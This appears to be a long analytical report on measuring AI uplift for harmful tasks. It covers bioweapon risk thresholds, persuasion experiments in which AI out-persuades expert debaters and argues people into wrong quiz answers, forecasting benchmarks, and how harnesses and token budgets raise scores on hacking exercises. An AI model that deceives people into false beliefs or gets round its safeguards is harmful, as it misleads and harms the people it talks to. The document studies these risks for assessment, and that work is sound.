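Michael Imperiale, a virologist quoted in Hindustan Times, considers troubleshooting an essential skill that people can't learn from a textbook alone. But AI models now easily beat experts on a written test of troubleshooting. If the models learned this from text, some tacit knowledge was easier to write down than people thought.

The written test leaves out part of the skill, however, because whoever writes a question has already noticed the relevant facts and put them into technical language. In the lab, a novice has to see that the cells look unhealthy, realise that this matters and describe it well enough for the AI to help. About 40% of the AI group in the trial never uploaded a picture. A model could prompt users for one or process live video, so this obstacle may shrink as the tools improve and people learn to use them.

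Choosing what to do next is also harder than answering a prepared question. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this with 20 decisions from the records of real projects in drug discovery and genomics. AI agents received the evidence available at the time and had to propose the next experiment. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided.

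The models were good at interpreting earlier experiments. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge but often failed to use it without being told what mattered. An expert can supply such a hint, but a novice usually can't. This may help explain why AI that does so well on written tests helped beginners so little.

LabBench is a small test by a company that hopes to work with AI developers, and each agent tried each task only once. Agents may also have lost points for sensible alternatives to a laboratory's decision, which isn't always the best one. The tasks involved research at the edge of current knowledge, which an attacker copying a known method might not need to do.

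### Known weapons and new ones

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. A company can reasonably take precautions before it knows that a danger is real, so these decisions don't show that novices with AI can make a weapon.

In its own trials, Anthropic found that people using its models made noticeably better plans for acquiring biological weapons. It applied a stricter safety level to Claude Opus 4 partly for this reason. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier trials of this kind had only about eight to ten participants. Those trials also tested planning, where AI gives the most help, rather than laboratory work.

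Anthropic now has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. An AI can help with a known weapon without being better than human experts, as long as it passes on enough of what they know to people who lack that knowledge. Improvements in its written answers, designs and troubleshooting are all relevant to this, and the main uncertainty is how much a novice can do with that help in the lab.

A novel weapon is different because no expert has worked out how to make it. An AI would have to contribute something that skilled people couldn't easily find themselves, and most of the worrying users would be experts with a laboratory. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Trials with novices can't test that judgement.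 Researchers would need to compare experienced biologists with and without AI on unfamiliar but harmless laboratory problems, and the large trials so far have not done this.

Reflection AI was less concerned about its own model, Beam. It rated Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited", even though Beam scored 61% on the test about human pathogens, about twice the typical expert's score and the highest of the 13 models. The two findings can both be right, because four other models that people could already download scored 60% or more. Releasing Beam may therefore have added little to what an attacker could learn, even if such models as a group have added a lot.

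## Are AI systems better than people at persuading others and predicting events?

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" ("particularly teams of humans and especially if ...") at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". Both predictions appear in *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. We might expect AI to do better than this, because forecasting and persuasion consist largely of thinking and using words.

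They made both predictions for the same reason: they think chance has a large effect on the results and trained people already do nearly as well as chance allows.

Neither a tie between AI and people nor an AI win over untrained people would refute either prediction. A win over trained individuals would be evidence against the predictions, and a win over a team with good software would be stronger evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor set no deadline, so later evidence could refute the predictions but never finally confirm them. They also admit that they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience when persuading someone.

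### Debaters and canvassers

Earlier comparisons of AI with human persuaders gave mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the size of the effect varied widely, mostly with the context, and in some studies AI did no better than people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with much stronger human persuaders. Its four experiments included 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows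 how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
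| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | About eight more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's own effect was about 13 points. The last row compares the debaters only with the AI systems in the same experiment, so its figures add up to slightly more than that.

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies to argue for and competed for a top prize of £1,000. During coaching, they could read the AI's instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

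No individual did reliably better than AI either. The highest estimate for any person in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for AI. Each person held only a few conversations, so the statistical method pulls individual estimates towards the group average. An analysis without this adjustment gave no stronger evidence of an exceptional human.

The AI systems wrote much faster than the debaters. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In one experiment, some of the AI systems had to write at about the debaters' length and speed, and their lead over the coached debaters fell to zero (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Slowing down a model doesn't make it less intelligent, so this is good evidence that the AI systems won by producing more text in the time available.

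Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text helped because it contained more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when they limited the AI. Across the experiments, groups that made more claims persuaded people more, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims did. This evidence is weaker because longer messages differ in other ways too. But participants were very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up.

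Narayanan and Kapoor regard human slowness as irrelevant to most tasks, but here it seems to account for the whole difference. Simple tools, such as a file of prepared answers, might help people keep up. Debaters couldn't use one because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text. A person who pasted in an AI's replies would presumably do as well as the AI, but then the AI would be doing most of the persuading.

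### Donations and wrong answers

People can change their opinion about a policy without spending any money, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

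This makes AI more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio is very uncertain. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with a plausible range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. Canvassers may also be less persuasive in text than in speech.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated. Fading is a serious problem for someone who wants to change a country's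 politics permanently, but it hardly matters to a fraudster, who only needs the victim to stay convinced until the money arrives.

Giving a few pence to a children's charity is very different from falling for a fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised an earlier test, in which an AI tried to get people to give a £20 bonus to charity, on the grounds that people often donate willingly. Someone who gives to Save the Children gets what they paid for and may be glad of it, whereas a fraud victim pays for something that doesn't exist.

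*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing fraud. People took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Of these quiz takers, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. On each question, the persuader had to argue for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer.

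People chose the right answer 89% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85% when a human did. They chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% when a human did. Some would have chosen the wrong answer without any persuasion, so the last two figures overstate how often the deception worked. But that applies equally to both groups, so it can't explain Claude's higher rate.

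As in fraud, people lost money because they believed something false. However, the sums were small, and the human persuaders were ordinary online workers with no special training. Claude's influence also declined during the quiz, while the humans' did not. AI might therefore be less effective at frauds that take months, such as fake romances. But a persuader who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time is easier to catch than a fraudster who tells one consistent story.

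A persuader can also get people to act against their interests in two ways. The first is to deceive them about what will happen, as a fraudster does, and the second is to get them to accept a loss they can see coming, for example by talking an employee into handing over a password when he knows he could be dismissed for it. Liu and colleagues tested a mild form of the first, but neither study tested the second.

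AI has beaten trained people at changing opinions and raising small donations, and untrained people at deception that costs the victim money. Together, these results make the prediction about persuasion look less likely to hold, but they don't test it directly, because none of these experiments compared AI with trained people at persuading someone to accept a serious loss. Researchers could make this comparison by giving participants £50 each and having AI compete with experienced salespeople to sell them something worthless. They could return the money afterwards.

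AI that is no more persuasive than a person may still help a fraudster, because it can talk to thousands of people at once. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people a message reaches often matters more than how persuasive it is. They also point out that, to gain access to platforms, an AI still has to get past the checks platforms use to verify accounts.

### Scoring a forecast

Whether a forecaster was right is easier to judge, because an event either happens or doesn't. Researchers commonly use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 80% gets

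(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens
(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't

Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. If many events each have an 80% chance of happening, someone who says 80% every time will average 0.16, while someone who always says 60% or always says 100% will average 0.20. The best strategy is therefore to state the true probability. A more intelligent forecaster can get below 0.16 only by working out which events will happen, which may be impossible when the outcome depends on chaos.

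According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, top professional forecasters on the website Metaculus scored 0.13 Brier points better than constant guesses of 50%. Constant 50% guesses score 0.25, which implies a score of about 0.12 for the professionals. Nobody knows how much of that remaining error is irreducible.

### From clear defeat to near parity

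Superforecasters are people who have proved unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as well from 300 days away as ordinary forecasters could from 60.

Until recently, AI was clearly worse than the best people at forecasting. Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems compete with professional forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals led in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Their lead was 11 points on Metaculus's scale in the first quarter and 20 in the last, so AI wasn't catching up during that year. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that people were still ahead and projected that AI models would overtake its professionals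 by mid-2027.

Specialised systems improved faster than that. Developers take general-purpose models and add software that splits up a question, searches for evidence and combines several forecasts. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people took the first two places and a system from the start-up Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Metaculus users then gave AI a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. On 5 September an AI won it, and other AIs came second and fifth. That forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.72, but events given a 15% chance should still happen about one time in seven.

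A cup has only about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so the winner needs luck as well as skill. Partway through the summer cup, only two of the people from the spring cup's top ten were in the top ten again, and the Preseen system that had come third in the spring was 40th. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The cups are good evidence that AI can now compete with strong human forecasters, but weaker evidence about which is better.

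ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, has many more questions. Some come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Superforecasters still led on both kinds in March 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was slightly ahead of them on the market questions.

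"Indistinguishable" here means that the test couldn't rule out equal accuracy. For Cassi's system, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time if the two were equally good. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%, so there could easily be a real gap. The institute thinks the results fit parity better than a clear AI lead.

### Copying the market

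The human forecasts in ForecastBench date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the people in 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Its own superforecasters discuss each question and keep revising their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but its objection matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which they applied particularly to teams.

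A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* complained that the benchmark favors humans, because it compares one model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. The median of many independent guesses is usually better than a typical individual's guess, so the humans had some of the advantages of a team, but without discussion.

AI systems may also do well by copying the market price, which they can see for many market questions and which is already a good forecast. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous author, found in *The copier line* that, as of 11 August, no forecaster on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price after adjusting for 527 tests. Without that adjustment, about 26 of the tests would look like successes by luck at the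 usual 5% threshold. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price. Matching the superforecasters on these questions may therefore take little more than following the market closely.

Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test of forecasts of American interest rates. The AI did about as well as the market but relied on it heavily. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters gave the cut a 100% chance, while the AI at one point gave it less than 90%. A 90% forecast would have earned a Brier score of 0.01, where lower is better, and the superforecasters scored zero. With a difference that small, it would take many such decisions to establish who is better.

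### Has the forecasting prediction failed?

AI has probably caught up with trained individuals on ordinary forecasting questions, but it hasn't clearly overtaken them. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI wouldn't gain a meaningful lead, so their prediction still stands. AI hasn't yet been tested against a team of trained people with tools, which is their stronger condition. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* says the company has invited the leading AI developers to a live contest with its superforecasters and that none has accepted.

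The tests also cover much more than geopolitics. One ForecastBench market question was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) may eventually allow a better comparison, because it records predictions of the same political events by experts, Metaculus users and three AI systems, but they made their forecasts on different dates, so some had more recent news than others.

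Alexander considers forecasting a great test of whether human ability is near a natural limit. If AI gets no better at forecasting than the best people, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion too. Daniel Reeves disagrees in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He expects AI to become far better than people at most things but only slightly better at forecasting, because most events we want to predict are about as chaotic as next month's weather. He thinks a plateau in forecasting would be weak evidence of a limit on other skills, just as a failure to improve at a children's game of pure luck would be. He accepts persuasion as a more meaningful test.

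Reeves is more convincing on this point. If AI's forecasting ability plateaued, that would show that events are hard to predict, but an AI doesn't need to predict elections to find flaws in software. If AI instead became much better at forecasting than the best human teams, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since they expected people to remain competitive at forecasting.

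### How better forecasts could help someone do harm

Alexander uses three rough comparisons, including one with chess, to estimate how much better the best possible forecaster could be. If a prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, he estimates that the best possible AI would give it 54%, 56% or 62% on average, depending on the comparison. He calls this napkin maths, and chess in particular is a questionable guide to politics. But even the highest estimate would be a modest advantage for someone with a single chance. A thief who improved his odds of guessing which of two nights a building will be empty from 50% to 62% would still be wrong 38% of the time.

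A small advantage is worth more to someone who can use it repeatedly. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This doesn't prove that his AI was more accurate than the best people, because an AI can also profit by searching hundreds of markets for mistakes before anyone else corrects them. Winning bets is not itself a harmful task, but a group that won as much could spend the money on equipment or staff for one.

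Planners usually need answers to conditional questions, such as what a country's allies will do if it is invaded. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI was significantly worse at these questions than at ordinary ones. Experts whom Alexander consulted thought that AI still trailed the top superforecasters on conditional questions. Success in the Metaculus Cup is therefore weak evidence that AI can predict how people will respond to an attack.

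A criminal's most important questions may also be about private facts, such as when a guard takes his break. He might learn this by watching the building for a week, but not by reading public news. Public information helps more with large political or financial plans, and AI can collect it quickly. The forecaster who works with Preseen says that AI can do a week of his research in half an hour, and that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question.

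The biggest change so far is probably the drop in cost. A forecast from the company FutureSearch took five minutes and cost Alexander $8, whereas a team of human superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. People who could never have hired such a team can now get advice of perhaps similar quality. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* mentions hedge funds and the British government among the early customers. One of Preseen's founders worries that Russia or China may have better systems. A better forecast can also make an attack less likely, since a government that learns its invasion would probably fail has a good reason to call it off.

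## How much of the gain comes from intelligence, and how much from tools, information and computing time?

Suppose a weak AI model and a strong one attempt the same harmful task, with and without a set of tools. The table gives invented success rates.

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 5% | 15% |
| Strong model | 20% | 60% |

The strong model with tools succeeds 55 percentage points more often than the weak model without them. If we switch to the strong model first, intelligence adds 15 points and the tools add the other 40. If we add the tools first, they add 10 points and intelligence adds 45. Intelligence therefore accounts for 27% or 82% of the gain, depending on the order, and neither order is more correct.

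This happens because the effects of tools and intelligence multiply. The strong model is four times as likely to succeed as the weak one, with or without tools, and tools triple either model's chances. Of the 55 points, using the strong model alone adds 15, using tools alone adds 10, and the other 30 appear only when both are present. We could split those 30 equally, crediting intelligence with 30 points in total and tools with 25, but the equal split would be our choice rather than a measurement.

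The effects of tools and intelligence don't always multiply. If a program does the whole job, a weak model that runs it may do as well as a strong one. Success rates also can't exceed 100%, so the strong model's 60% success rate couldn't triple. Intelligence generally has no fixed share of the gain, so researchers can only measure how much a better model adds with certain tools, or how much certain tools add to a particular model.

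### Do generally able models score higher on dangerous tests?

Another approach is to compare many models to see whether those with more general ability also do better on dangerous material. This requires a measure of general ability, which psychologists derive for humans from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. AI models show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation. This implies a correlation of about 0.75 between two typical benchmarks.

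Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, calculated a general score for 26 chat models from 12 benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then compared it with the models' scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of hazardous knowledge. The correlations were 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (They print these as negative numbers because they scored the test so that a higher mark meant a safer model.)

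Those correlations are about as high as they would be if the hazardous questions were just another general exam. The general score was calculated from the 12 benchmarks and accounted for 71% of the variation in them, so a typical benchmark had a correlation of about √0.71, or 0.84, with it. But Ren and colleagues also found that models with higher general scores were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safeguards.

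The models in that study are now old, and nobody seems to have published the same calculation for the models of 2026. They also ranged from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to at least 70 billion, and a wide range makes a correlation look stronger. Height, for example, predicts basketball skill very well in a mixed group of children and adults, but much less well among professionals. The leading open-weight models of 2026 rank differently from one biology test to the next. The study's test also measures knowledge, which is only a small part of most harmful tasks.

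### Ability or schooling?

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) examines whether correlated scores show that models have general intelligence or only that some have achieved more. A student who has taken more courses will do better in most exams without being any cleverer. Similarly, a developer with more money can train a larger model on more text, which will include more mathematics and more virology. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the hazardous biology questions correlated even more strongly with the amount of computing used in training (0.91) than with general ability.

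Statistical methods can remove part of this problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats each capability as a remainder plus a part that grows with the logarithm of the model's size. This helps to separate size from ability, but two models of the same size may still have been trained on different data.

Developers also train newer models more in particular fields and put better software around them. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's own figures for two tests of hacking skill. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 30.3%. As with Astra's success on Zero Energy, extra training on hacking may explain part of the improvement.

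To hold tools, instructions and computing time constant, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI with the same harness, instructions and computing budgets. The later models could solve more tasks on all five benchmarks, covering programming, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Later models could also solve more of the 71 hacking exercises given to a set of ten models. The improvement therefore came from the models, though it could still reflect training as well as intelligence.

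AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task collection. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because researchers often run each task only a few times. But if many are real, newer models often fail Häggström's condition for being more intelligent, which is that a model be no worse than its predecessor on any dimension.

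### The same model with more computing time

Computing time is easier to study because researchers can give a model more of it and change nothing else. They usually measure it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes while it works.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests that AISI and Irregular ran with much larger token budgets than usual. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

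Returns from larger token budgets diminish steeply. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. In that example, a 25-fold increase in tokens adds 25 percentage points, and if the pattern continued, the next 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens. But an attempt with the 50-million limit cost only about $10 on average, and 25 times that is $250, which many criminals could afford.

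AISI has since published figures that form a real version of the two-by-two table. They are 80% time horizons for hacking exercises.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent leading model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The newest models | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

The larger budget multiplies the horizon by six for the first model and by seven for the newest ones. Switching to the newest models multiplies it by 3 with the small budget and by 3.5 with the large one. These results are close to the invented example, in which each improvement multiplied the effect of the other. Switching to the newest models adds an hour and 20 minutes if it happens before the budget increase and ten hours if it happens after.

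The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest exercise in the collection took 12 hours when AISI described it in May. But the table shows that comparing models with different token budgets could easily mislead. The older model's horizon with 50 million tokens is twice that of the newest models with 2.5 million. The larger budget increased the older model's horizon sixfold. At the rate AISI estimated in February, a doubling every 4.7 months, developers would need about a year to achieve the same increase.

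More computing time doesn't help every model, however. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues studied five models, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. Three were still improving at the limit, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stopped making progress well short of the goal. A weak model with a large budget may just repeat its mistakes.

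The benefit of extra computing also depends on the task. Raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million added about 12 points on difficult mathematics problems. On a test of medical advice, a 600-fold increase added almost nothing. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. It would probably help less with laboratory work, where results can take days.

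Feedback on mistakes can itself improve performance. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers to the same question on Humanity's Last Exam. With the same models and maximum budgets, repeated attempts raised the success rate by 9 points without feedback and by 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right. An attacker whose target reveals which attempts have failed has a similar advantage.

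### The same model with a better memory

Harnesses can have even larger effects. A harmless example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Scores compare the number of actions a model needs with the number people need.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. The table shows Astra's scores at several settings for how much it reasons before acting.

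| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7% in the standard harness to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. Going from no reasoning effort to maximum effort added 27.5 points in the standard harness but only 1.9 in the Provider Adapter. Here the better harness removed most of the benefit of extra reasoning, at least partly because scores were already close to 100%.

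News reports exaggerated Astra's gain over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The 92-point gap shrinks to 55 points when both models use the standard harness. We would also need Sol's score on the same games with the Provider Adapter to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a hint, reporting that on a separate, public set of games Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise its history.

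Whether this memory counts as a tool or as part of the model's intelligence is partly a matter of definition. We count a person's memory as part of the person and a notebook as a tool, but for an AI both depend on software that somebody else can change. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies, and thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI objects that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards that reasoning doesn't measure their normal performance. Both positions are reasonable, but OpenAI's is more relevant to harm, because an attacker has no reason to use a harness that discards the model's earlier reasoning, and OpenAI offers the better settings to ordinary customers.

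Holding the harness constant can make a comparison unfair, because the harness may suit one model's training and not another's. A researcher who wants to know what each model can do has to find a good harness for each, but then can't say exactly how much of the difference in performance comes from the models alone.

### What makes an AI persuasive?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) separated several possible causes of AI persuasiveness. They had 19 AI models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 British adults and measured how far each conversation moved people's opinions on a 100-point scale. The average effect was about nine points, and the table shows how much various changes added.

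| Change | Extra effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the model's initial training | 1.6 points |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of simply to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| A second program that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Information about the person | 0.4 points |

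Larger models were more persuasive, but later training had a greater effect. Persuasion rose by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing, so a developer would need about 160 times as much computing to match the 3.5-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. A single sentence of instructions raised persuasion by more than a tenfold increase in computing did.

However, size isn't the same as intelligence, so the modest effect of size doesn't show that persuasion needs little intelligence. OpenAI also hasn't revealed everything it changed between the two versions, and the newer one may also reason better. The experiment can therefore separate the effect of size from that of later training, but not the effect of intelligence from that of a learned skill at persuasion.

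The program that picked replies made the most striking difference to a small model with eight billion parameters, raising its persuasive effect from about six points to nine, at least as much as the older GPT-4o achieved. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that people with few resources could build a highly persuasive AI. That is probably right, but the program that chose the small model's replies was itself a version of GPT-4o, so much of the judgement came from the larger model. Some of the improvement also came from using computing time to generate replies that nobody saw.

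### Tools that design genomes

Some tools do things that general intelligence can't yet do without them. The 16 working designs for bacteria-infecting viruses mentioned earlier came from a project at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, according to Hindustan Times. AI models called Evo 1 and Evo 2 generated the whole genomes.

Evo is a genome language model, which learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Reasoning alone is a poor way to find a working genome because there are too many possible sequences. DNA has four letters, so even a stretch of 100 letters has 4^100 possible versions, or about 10^60. A program that has learned which sequences resemble those of living things can ignore nearly all of these versions. No general chatbot seems to have composed a working genome unaided.

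Evo isn't very intelligent by most definitions, since it can't plan a burglary or explain why an experiment failed. Hindustan Times reports that a relatively small model can design new viruses or toxins with the right biological data, whereas general AI improves mainly through very large amounts of computing and data. A test of general ability would therefore give little warning of what such a tool can do.

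In the two-by-two table, the strong model without tools would be near zero on this task, however strong it was. Intelligence still matters, because somebody has to decide what to design, choose among hundreds of candidates and test them in a laboratory. In this project, a team of experts did that work. A general AI might eventually do much of the planning for people who know less. Access to both kinds of AI would then matter a great deal, since either alone might be of little use to those people.

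### People with the same tools

Comparisons between AI and people have the same problem as comparisons between models. Suppose an expert succeeds at the task in the first table 20% of the time without tools and 55% with them. The strong model with tools leads the expert by 40 points if the expert has no tools, and by five if the expert has them too. This difference is the main reason to take Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal seriously, even if one doubts their prediction that people will keep up.

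It isn't always clear what counts as having the same tools. In another test on ARC-AGI-3, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize regards the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers couldn't run code. But Astra wrote these programs itself, so they are evidence of its ability. A fair comparison would give people the same computer and let them write programs too. If they wrote nothing useful, that would be a real difference in capability.

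Computing time is harder to equalise, since a person can't be given 50 million tokens to think with. Giving both sides the same amount of money favours people on some tasks and AI on others. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of levels. But the run in which it scored 99.9% cost almost $19,000, enough to pay people to attempt more than 1,000 games, including a bonus for each one they completed. Equal budgets favour AI in hacking exercises, because $10 pays for a long attempt by an AI but only a few minutes of a professional's time.

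If human biologists and an AI both had a tool like Evo, they might do about equally well, because the tool does the hardest part of the task. If a test gave Evo only to the AI, the AI would do far better than the biologists, and nearly all of its advantage would come from Evo.

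## Does better performance on harmful tasks raise the overall risk?

Suppose criminals attempt 100 attacks a year, each with a 1% chance of success, so that on average one succeeds. If AI raises the chance to 3%, three succeed. If defenders then learn to stop two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded, the average falls back to one. The attackers are three times as good at their task, but they do no more damage than before.

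In general,

expected harm per year = N × p × (1 − d) × H

where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt would get past the old defences, d is the share of those successes that new defences prevent, and H is the average damage from a successful attack. Capability tests mostly measure p, but better AI can change the other three as well. If the attack becomes so easy that people try it 500 times a year, five attacks succeed despite the new defence.

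The average can also hide differences between targets. Suppose only half of the targets have the new defence. If attackers choose at random, two attacks a year succeed. If they work out which targets lack the defence and attack only those, three succeed, as many as if no target had it. If banks have the defence and hospitals don't, banks might become safer while hospitals suffer more attacks.

### From ability to expected deaths

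*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies a longer version of this formula to "lone wolf" attacks, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti asks what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped people design satisfactory attack plans.

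| | Without such AI | With such AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic from a lone-wolf attack | 0.15% a year | 1.05% a year |
| Expected deaths | 2,000 a year | 14,000 a year |

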